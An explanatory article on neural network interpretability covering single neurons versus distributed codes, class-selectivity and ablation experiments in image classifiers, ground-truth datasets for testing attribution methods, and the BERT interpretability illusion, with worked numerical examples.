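# Why single neurons can mislead, and how datasets with known answers test explanation methods

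## Neurons, concepts and the problem of checking an explanation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, for example the pixels of a photograph into a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the outputs are right on many examples. Interpretability research tries to explain how such networks work in terms people can follow. Researchers often pick one small element of the network and say what it represents, or take one input and say which parts of it mattered. Many of these explanations are convincing, but it is harder to find out whether they are true.

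### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in numbers from the input or from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and a is the neuron's activation, a single number for each input. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With weights 2 and −1 and no constant, the incoming numbers 3 and 4 give an activation of 2, while 1 and 4 give a sum of −2, so the activation is 0.

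Neurons are arranged in layers, and a layer's state for a given input is the list of its neurons' activations. In the basic version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, that list has 768 entries for each word. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" for any single entry in such a list, as does most work on language models.

Now take a layer of four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), in a network that has to tell apart a cat, a dog, a car and a bus. Two of the codes it could use are these:

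| Shown | One neuron per concept | A pattern over neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Bus | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the one-neuron code, the first neuron represents only "cat". The pattern code is a distributed representation, in which several neurons together represent each concept and each neuron helps represent several concepts. Its first neuron is still easy to interpret because it responds to both animals, but its second responds to cats and cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Someone who tested it only on photographs of animals would mistake it for a cat neuron, because it would respond only to the cats.

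The pattern code does contain a clean cat signal, which is the sum of the activations of neurons 1 and 2. This sum is 2 for a cat, 1 for a dog or a car, and 0 for a bus. A weighted combination of a layer's neurons like this one is called a direction. A single neuron is a direction where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Mathematically, a network's concepts don't have to line up with single neurons.

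Sharing neurons lets a network represent more things, because four on/off neurons have sixteen possible states. But the patterns can become ambiguous when things appear together. If this network's input contains both a cat and a bus, their combined patterns activate all four neurons. A dog and a car together give the same result. Shared codes work only when few things are present at a time, and superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, depends on the same condition.

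### Where the two views come from

Both codes began as ideas about brains. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the one-neuron view to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in 1967 predicted that single neurons would respond to faces, hands and other complex things. The name "grandmother cell" comes from a tall tale that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a surgeon removes some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother. The patient still remembers the blintzes on Thursday nights but not who cooked them, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. Horace Barlow's "neuron doctrine" of 1972 also emphasized single cells, but Barlow thought one cell could not carry all the aspects of a percept and proposed a small number of "cardinal" cells instead. Gross, whose laboratory had found face-selective cells in monkeys, adds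 that even the most selective of them usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of faces.

The opposing view took its modern form in the 1980s, among psychologists and computer scientists who built small artificial networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, defined the term as above and argued that such a code might be useful to a network. Suppose that neurons have to record the position of a point in a space of k dimensions, and that each neuron comes on when the point falls inside its own round zone of radius r. A line across the space crosses more zone boundaries when the zones are larger, and every crossing changes which neurons are on. With n neurons, the number of positions the code can distinguish along the line grows in proportion to n × rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as precise. If each neuron instead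 has a small zone to itself, precision grows only with the kth root of n, and doubling the precision in six dimensions takes 64 times as many neurons. Neurons that respond to larger zones therefore give a more precise code, again provided that few points are present at once. The argument shows what a network could gain from such a code, but not that training finds one.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that concepts correspond to complex patterns over many neurons, and rejected the hypothesis that each neuron has roughly the meaning of a word. On this view, the system can be described exactly only in terms of its neurons and their weights, and any description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Smolensky offered this as a hypothesis and thought a serious test of the approach was at least a decade away.

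### Three claims about one neuron

When researchers call a neuron "the cat neuron", they may mean that it responds to cats, that its activity indicates whether a cat is present, or that the network uses it to deal with cats. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it proved the others.

It is easiest to show that a neuron responds to a concept. The usual method is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most, called the top-activating examples. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2017 study that took the 20 five-word snippets with the highest activations for each neuron and had people name what they shared. A neuron can pass this test and still be useless for identifying what the input shows. Neuron 2 in the pattern code responds to every cat, but when it is on, the picture is as likely to show a car as a cat.

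To find out what can be read from neurons, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the concept from the activations alone. But a high score may reflect the probe more than the neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) had two kinds of probe predict grammatical properties such as tense and gender from the best-ranked neurons of a multilingual BERT. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe did better with randomly chosen or deliberately bad neurons than the other did with its own top picks.

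Even a good explanation of what a neuron responds to leaves open whether the neuron is special. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) cites a study that found finely tuned, category-specific neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition. Leaving those neurons out of the analysis made no difference to how well the categories could be told apart. This result is sometimes slightly overstated. The experimenters excluded the neurons only from the analysis, so the result shows that the other neurons carried enough information to tell the categories apart, but it doesn't directly show what the monkey's brain relied on.

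Testing whether a model uses a neuron requires intervening on it. The most common method is ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, to see what changes in the output. Antverg and Belinkov tried this on fifty neurons in an early layer, chosen because their average values differed most between masculine and feminine Spanish words. Setting all fifty to zero produced errors in 1% of the model's word predictions, and none of those errors changed only the word's gender. When they instead pushed the same neurons towards their typical values for the other gender, 49% of predictions were wrong, and in 37% of all predictions the model gave the right word in the wrong gender.

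The ablation alone would have suggested that the model did not use these neurons. Redundancy probably explains much of the difference between the ablation and push results, since about 400 of the layer's 768 neurons could be set to zero without affecting the output. If the rest of the layer still carries the gender, silencing fifty neurons has little effect, while pushing them introduces the wrong gender. But the push was strong, up to eight times the average difference between the genders for the top-ranked neuron. It is better evidence that the model can be steered through these neurons than that it normally uses them.

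The same experiments show a difference between the neurons a probe can read a property from and the neurons the model uses. In most of the intervention tests on this model, the ranking method that was best at picking small sets of neurons for a probe was worse than the other methods at picking neurons that changed the intended property when altered.

A neuron can also matter to the output while hardly responding. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, trained a small network to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They then removed its neurons in many combinations and averaged the difference each neuron made, which game theorists call the Shapley value. One neuron's activation barely fluctuated, so a search by activation alone would have missed it. But its contribution to the output was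 large, because later steps in the network heavily transformed its faint signal.

### Describing a unit, scoring an input

An explanation of a single neuron or a direction is usually a description, such as "names of cities" or "verbs in the past tense". The description covers every input the network might receive, including untested ones. It can apply to any unit, meaning any single number read from inside the network.

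An attribution gives each part of a single input (or sometimes each neuron) a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap with the important pixels highlighted.

Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, built a small case where the right scores are easy to see. They made up a lender who gives every applicant with a job the score

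8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4

and accepts anyone who reaches 32. Here x₁ stands for length of employment, x₂ for credit rating and x₃ for debt payments as a share of income, each as a small whole number. Take someone with more than three years in the job (x₁ = 5), a fairly good rating (x₂ = 2) and moderate debts (x₃ = 1). Employment adds 72 points, credit adds 24, debt takes away 1, and the total is 99. Strike out the employment term and the score falls to 27, a rejection. Strike out the credit term and it is still 75. An attribution that puts credit first for this applicant has got it wrong.

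This works neatly because the formula is a sum. In another of their datasets, the energy that trips consume is the product of the number of trips, their length and other factors. If either the number or the length is zero, the total is zero, so how to divide the credit between them is partly a matter of convention, even when the formula is known.

### Why nobody can mark the answers

In the lender's case, we can check an explanation against a formula. For an ordinary trained network, the only formula is the network itself, with all its weights, which is what we were trying to explain. We lack a ground truth, meaning a correct explanation that is known because someone built the data, the unit or the network to have it. Amiri and colleagues point out that other areas of computer science routinely test new methods against verified answers, while research on explanations mostly has not.

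An obvious substitute is to ask people whether a heatmap looks sensible, or to compare it with regions they marked beforehand. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, keeps a catalogue of evaluation methods that treats this as a test of plausibility, meaning whether an explanation fits human expectations. Plausibility differs from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the network computes. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap that highlights the water is faithful, but a judge who expects to see the boat highlighted will mark it down and prefer one that highlights the hull, which hides the flaw. Judges may also reject a faithful heatmap because the network found a good cue that no person thought of. A heatmap can even look sensible without depending much on what the network learned, so one check replaces the trained weights with random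 numbers to see whether the heatmap changes.

Descriptions of units have the same weakness, because a person who reads twenty snippets will nearly always find something they share. Sajjad and colleagues list this subjectivity as a drawback of judging neurons by eye, and add that neurons that are meaningful only as a group are hard to spot. Ablation can't simply replace visual inspection, because a layer of 768 neurons contains 294,528 pairs and roughly 10⁷⁹ different sets of fifty, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible groups.

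### Three places to put a known answer

The solution is to choose the correct answer in advance and build it into the data, a unit or the whole network.

The known answer is most often built into the data. The DFKI catalogue lists images of simple shapes labelled by a rule about the shapes, mosaics where the evidence is in one tile, and hidden triggers that change the network's prediction whenever they appear. All of these assume, as the catalogue states, that a network that predicts well must be using the intended evidence. That assumption can fail. The networks that Amiri and colleagues trained on the lender's decisions got every case right, but there were only 54 cases and the networks had seen all of them in training, so they could have done it by memorising the cases. If they did, the lender's formula would correctly describe the data but quite possibly not how the networks make their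 predictions.

Researchers can test an explanation method on a unit whose function they already know. They can construct a weighted sum of neurons that rises for one chosen concept, give it to a method that writes descriptions, and check whether the description identifies that concept. However, units that arise in ordinary training may respond much less cleanly to a single concept.

The most thorough option is to set every weight so that the network carries out a known procedure, which gives each part a known role. *Representation Biases* cites case studies in which standard neuroscience analyses, applied to well-understood computing systems, did not give the expected results. Hinton and colleagues warned, however, that people find it easier to believe they understand a network if they put in all the connections themselves, and that "this understanding can often be illusory" if the network's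 behavior depends on the whole pattern of influences among its neurons.

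## Neurons that respond to one class, and whether the network needs them

Image classifiers are convenient for testing whether a network depends on neurons that respond to one class, because every picture in the dataset already has a label. Researchers can measure how strongly a neuron prefers one label, silence it and count the new mistakes. Several groups did this between 2018 and 2023, and their results seemed to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement arose because the groups counted different kinds of mistakes and silenced different numbers of neurons at a time.

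### Scoring a neuron's preference

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. They ran test images through a trained network, averaged each neuron's activation separately for every class, and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The activations are never negative, so the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A neuron that averages 6 on frogs and 2 on the other nine classes of a ten-class dataset has an index of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index depends only on the ratio of the two averages, and an index of 0.35 means that μ_max is about twice μ_rest.

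Very different neurons can get the same score. Neuron 2 in the pattern code responds equally to cats and cars. It averages 1 for its top class and 1/3 across the rest, so its score is also 0.5.

The index is also a poor measure of how reliably a neuron detects its class. A neuron that activates for 10% of dog pictures and 1% of all other pictures scores 0.82, even though it misses 90% of the dogs. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on more than 5,000 units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and concluded that this index gives misleadingly high values. The most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images outside it, or both.

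### Silencing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues investigated whether selective units matter more than others. They tested a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). The two larger networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small filter at every position in the image. The responses of one filter at all positions form a channel, which the researchers treated as one unit. They set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much the error on test images rose.

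If the network relied mainly on selective units, silencing those should do the most damage. The researchers tested this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for the digit network, which is close to zero. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, silencing selective units did no more damage than silencing unselective ones.

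The weaknesses of the index don't fully explain this. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class and can be high for units that carry information about several classes. They concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading, and suggested that such units might even be harmful. A later study of AlexNet and similar networks, *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), reported that classification improved when selective units were deleted.

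In the same 2018 experiments, Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they silenced more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also lost less accuracy when units were silenced than the five that did worst. At least in these networks, heavy dependence on a few units went with poor generalisation.

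### Copies, layers and averages

Silencing one unit at a time can miss a unit's role entirely if the network has a spare. Suppose that neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else. The network adds them up and answers "cat" when the sum exceeds 0.5:

| Silenced | Sum for a cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | Cat |
| A only | 1 | Cat |
| B only | 1 | Cat |
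| A and B | 0 | Not a cat |

Single-unit ablation gives both neurons an importance of zero, although the network has no other way to recognise a cat.

*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) discusses identical neurons like these and the reverse problem. For example, a picture might belong to the first of two classes if exactly one of two on/off neurons is on. Each neuron may be on for half the pictures in each class, which gives it a selectivity of 0, but the network needs both neurons to tell the classes apart.

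Because of such redundancy, Amjad and colleagues silenced neurons cumulatively, in order of their scores. They used small networks without channels and averaged the results over 35 to 50 trained copies. Their selectivity score differs from the index above, but it is also high for a neuron that behaves differently for one class. When they ranked all the neurons of a network together, high scores predicted importance poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But when they ranked each layer separately, silencing the selective or informative neurons usually did more damage than silencing random ones.

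Amjad and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. In the digit network, first-layer neurons had low scores, but everything later in the network depended on them. Second-layer neurons had high scores, and many were redundant. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons across the whole network therefore took out mostly first-layer neurons and did great damage.

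This explains less of the 2018 result than it might seem to. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and still found the negative relationship in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Their convolutional networks mostly used batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained that way. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) cumulatively removed channels from one part at a time of a 50-layer ImageNet network. Removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle parts, but more in the last part. So the original finding seems to hold for large convolutional networks, except near the output, where a classifier has to separate the classes.

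In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) raise a more damaging objection, which concerns how importance is measured. They examined a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop on one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

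Silencing any unit will hurt some class the most, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations into randomly chosen directions, set one direction to zero and rotated the result back. This usually did less damage to the worst-hit class than silencing a single unit. Individual units were therefore more specialised than random combinations of them.

Zhou and colleagues agreed that selectivity does not predict a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict how much accuracy drops for the class most affected. Two of the original researchers replied in Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They accepted that this relationship was significant but called it relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Both sets of results seem consistent with some highly selective units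 being critical for a class and many being unimportant.

The per-class approach has also worked outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that silencing 26 neurons that an audio model shared between classical music and jazz affected the model's genre classification more than silencing randomly chosen neurons.

### Training a network to be less selective

Even when mistakes are counted by class, ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether a network has to develop selective neurons to classify well. This is because the network's other weights were adjusted during training with the removed neuron in place.

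Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, got round this by changing the training. Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they added the selectivity index to it:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − α μ_SI

The sum is the usual classification loss, where y_c is 1 if class c is correct and 0 if not, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives that class. Only the probability of the correct class therefore affects the sum. The term μ_SI is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. Setting the constant α to a negative value penalises selectivity, and setting it to a positive value rewards it.

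Suppose that α is −1 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.50. The classification loss is 0.69, and an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 would lower the total by 0.13, as much as raising the probability of the correct class to 0.57. The total loss therefore favors lower selectivity wherever the network can classify without it.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. They used three standard convolutional designs, training ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes) and both ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

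| Network | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, stronger penalty | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | Cut 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, stronger penalty | Cut about 20-fold | About 2% lower |
| VGG16 | Cut 5-fold | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, stronger penalty | Cut 10-fold | About 1% lower |

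Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest reward, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet20, the reward also left many units permanently silent, which might have explained the loss of accuracy. But most of the loss remained when the researchers switched to an activation function that kept every unit active.

The penalty harmed accuracy least in the early layers. When applied to only the first three layers, it improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. When applied to the last three, it raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point and lowered ResNet20's. This fits the ablation results, in which selective units mattered most near the output.

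### Had the selectivity only moved?

The penalty looks at single units, so a network could escape it by spreading the same selectivity over several of them. Suppose that unit A has an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and unit B the reverse. Both have a selectivity of 1. Now replace them with two mixtures, P = 2A + B and Q = A + 2B:

| | Cat | Dog | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
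| Q | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2P − Q | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The index for each unit has fallen by two thirds, but the direction 2P − Q still separates cats from dogs perfectly. If training had only made this change, the experiment would be evidence about the choice of units, not about whether the network needs selectivity.

Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways, first with canonical correlation analysis, a statistical comparison that is unaffected by reversible mixing of this kind. If the penalty had only mixed the units, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one about as closely as two penalised networks with different random starting weights resemble each other. Penalised and ordinary networks differed by more than that at every penalty except the weakest in ResNet18, and at every penalty in ResNet20.

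They then searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, whereas it should have stayed the same if selectivity had only moved from single units into combinations of units. It remained above the selectivity of the single units throughout. In the last two convolutional layers, close to the output, it hardly changed, so some selectivity probably survived in combinations of units there.

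Together, the checks are good evidence that these classifiers can do without much of the class selectivity they normally develop. But training with a penalty produces a different network, so an ordinary network may still use its selectivity. The one that Zhou and colleagues studied got worse at recognising bedrooms when its bed unit was removed.

### Selective neurons early in training

Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, investigated why training produces so much selectivity if it is mostly unnecessary. They followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through all the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle parts but stayed high in the last part.

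The researchers then penalised selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network, with α at −20, and varied when the penalty began. A penalty applied from the start reduced accuracy for the rest of training. When the penalty began after five epochs, or even after just one, the network did almost as well as one trained without it, so the sensitive period was the first pass through the data. When the researchers lifted an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

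Ablation during training gave similar but less clear results. In the early and middle parts of the network, removing selective channels generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, most clearly in one of the three blocks of layers. Even in those first epochs, removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a new network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so all its layers learn crude shortcuts to the class at the same time. The selective neurons in a trained network would then be left over from this early stage. In support of this idea, they found that early and late layers represented images similarly at first, but much less so later. They acknowledge that this explanation is still speculative.

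Another possible explanation is that any strong extra term in the loss disrupts training in the first epoch. Strongly *rewarding* selectivity in the first four epochs also made the network much worse, and a mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference whenever it began. The experiments show that training is easily disrupted in this period, but they are weaker evidence that class-selective neurons have a particular function then.

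### Better hypotheses, and concepts that are not classes

These disputes lasted as long as they did partly because claims that neurons are "important" were too vague to test. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and ask researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They show how to improve one in steps:

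- **Very weak:** Neurons selective for a feature are the foundation of how networks work. No result could count against this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
- **Weak:** If feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons. This is testable, but such neurons could exist without doing anything useful.
- **Average:** If feature selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating these neurons should lower accuracy.
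- **Strong:** Ablating neurons selective for, say, curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on patterns over many neurons, then removing a curve-selective *direction* should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The 2018 correlations between selectivity and overall damage roughly tested the average version. Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing the strong version, because they looked for damage in the classes where it should appear and compared units with directions. But they used random directions, and a fair test of the rival hypothesis needs directions chosen because they are selective for the feature in question.

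The strong version is also about curves, while nearly all the experiments above were about class labels. Morcos and colleagues noted in 2018 that they had not measured selectivity for other features and that their results might not apply to those features. The index can give a low score to a neuron that detects such a feature perfectly. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so a neuron with an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle has a μ_max of 1 and a μ_rest of 5/9, and scores only 0.29. A perfect detector of something equally common in every class, such as objects that face left, scores 0. A network with almost no class selectivity could therefore be full of neurons that each respond to one clear concept.

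Some evidence suggests that such neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita in which ablating units tuned to the orientation of edges did more harm than ablating untuned ones. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied more complex concepts in a version of VGG16 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They silenced each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to find which mattered most for distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on this task from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

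With only those 20 units left in the layer, the network still distinguished ski resorts from other scenes 77.7% of the time, although it could hardly recognise anything else. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a human concept tended to be important for many classes, while units important for one class or none were harder to interpret. This is roughly what we would expect if the network recognises classes by combining shared parts like snow and trees, and a class selectivity index is a poor way to find such parts.

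Even so, a unit that matches a concept may be a poor detector of it. One unit in the same network responded to airplanes, though the training data had no airplane label. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, with both groups weighted equally. But only two of ImageNet's thousand classes are airplanes. If the error rate is the same for both groups, about 99 of every 100 pictures above the threshold show something else. Gale and colleagues found the same kind of problem in units that others had described as object detectors, including some in VGG16.

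## One BERT neuron that seemed to mean something different in each text collection

Most text has no labels like those on ImageNet's pictures, so people who study language models often judge a neuron by the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with four collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The top sentences from any one collection usually had something obvious in common, but what they shared changed from one collection to the next.

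### Neuron 221

The four collections contained 624,712 sentences in total:

| Collection | Contents | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| Wikipedia passages | Text from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia sample | A random part of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Novels | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

The researchers used the basic version of BERT with no extra training. BERT adds a special marker to the start of every text, and the activations at that marker in the last layer often serve as a summary of the sentence. Each sentence therefore became a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, which we can picture as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. To rank the sentences along a direction v, the researchers computed a projection score for each embedding x:

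score = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈

For a single neuron, the score is just its activation.

On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Judging by these alone, it looks like a neuron for song titles. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences included one about a new stadium for Everton football club, one about a British pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940 and one about a record contract for the band Queen. All three began with a date, so here the neuron seems to respond to dated events. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

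### Blind annotation

Neuron 221 might have been a fluke, so six annotators read many more sets of ten sentences. Each set held the ten top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the ten top-activating sentences for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators read each set and noted any pattern, meaning any property several sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

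| Ten sentences shown | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns included relationship advice, school districts, Windows 8 and flirtation. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

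A random direction mixes all 768 neurons with arbitrary weights, and there is no reason to expect that training gave it a meaning. But the top sentences for random directions shared a pattern just as often as those for single neurons. The patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. Comparing neurons only with random sentences would have made single neurons look successful, because their top sentences shared a pattern 80% of the time, against 14% for random sentences.

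With samples of only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points either way. The published counts for the separate collections, five to eight neuron sets each, add up to exactly 25, so it is unclear how many neurons the annotators read in more than one collection. The average of 2.5 depends on that number. The experiment is good evidence that top sentences often share a pattern whatever the direction, but it doesn't show whether neurons are slightly better than random directions.

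### Why one direction gives several patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The collections occupy separate regions of the embedding space, sentences that lie close together tend to be alike, and annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there.

The first two causes are enough to produce the effect. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, and that each row below stands for a tight cluster of similar sentences:

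| Collection | Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.6 × neuron 1 − 0.8 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 4 | 5 | −1.6 |
| Questions | Mathematics | 2 | 6 | −3.6 |
| Questions | Careers | 1 | 4 | −2.6 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | 5 | −4 | 6.2 |
| Encyclopedia | Census figures | 3 | −6 | 6.6 |
| Encyclopedia | Animals | 2 | −3 | 3.6 |

The ten questions that rank highest on neuron 1 are all about songs, while the ten highest-ranking encyclopedia sentences are all about dated events. These two clusters are far apart (a distance of 9.1, compared with 2.2 between songs and mathematics), so the network does not represent songs and dated events as similar. Each is the cluster that lies furthest along neuron 1 in its collection. The direction in the last column picks out songs and census figures instead. Every direction has some cluster at its far end, which is why random directions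 also produce readable patterns.

Neuron 2 is positive for every question and negative for every encyclopedia sentence, a simple pattern that this method would miss. Someone who ranked only the questions would find questions about mathematics at the top and call the neuron a mathematics neuron.

In BERT itself, a linear classifier accurately identified the source collection of most sentences, so the collections occupy largely separate regions. The evidence that nearby sentences cause the patterns is weaker. The researchers measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to each other and to their nearest neighbours in the whole space, and how far the two sets of similarities overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. Both overlaps are small, and although the difference between them was statistically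 significant overall, it was not significant in either Wikipedia collection alone.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

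As for annotator error, two of the six annotators found fewer than 0.6 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns probably depended on who was annotating.

### Concepts that hold everywhere, and concepts that don't

None of this means that BERT's directions are meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the embedding space could represent a concept:

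- **Global:** The concept becomes more common as we move along a direction, wherever we start.
- **Dataset-level:** The same is true, but only in the region where one collection's sentences lie.
- **Local:** Sentences with the concept form a cluster, but there is no direction along which the concept steadily becomes more common.

They looked for the first two kinds by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. They did this for 915 words and punctuation marks that were common in all four collections. Ranking five groups by a word's frequency can give 120 different orders, and only two of these are a steady rise or fall, so chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs of neuron and word. The actual figure in each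 collection was between 23% and 30%.

The relationship held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. We would expect about 0.5% if the collections had these rates but were otherwise unrelated, so some global directions seem to exist. But only about one in fourteen of the relationships visible in a single collection held in all four. The items that passed most often were quotation marks and words like "can", "is" and "are", which are much less specific than song titles or dated events.

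### Are neurons better than random directions?

Random directions had already seemed as meaningful as single neurons in image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions, in a digit classifier and in AlexNet. Units and random directions both picked out groups of images with clear similarities. The researchers concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole rather than in individual units, but they judged the similarities by eye.

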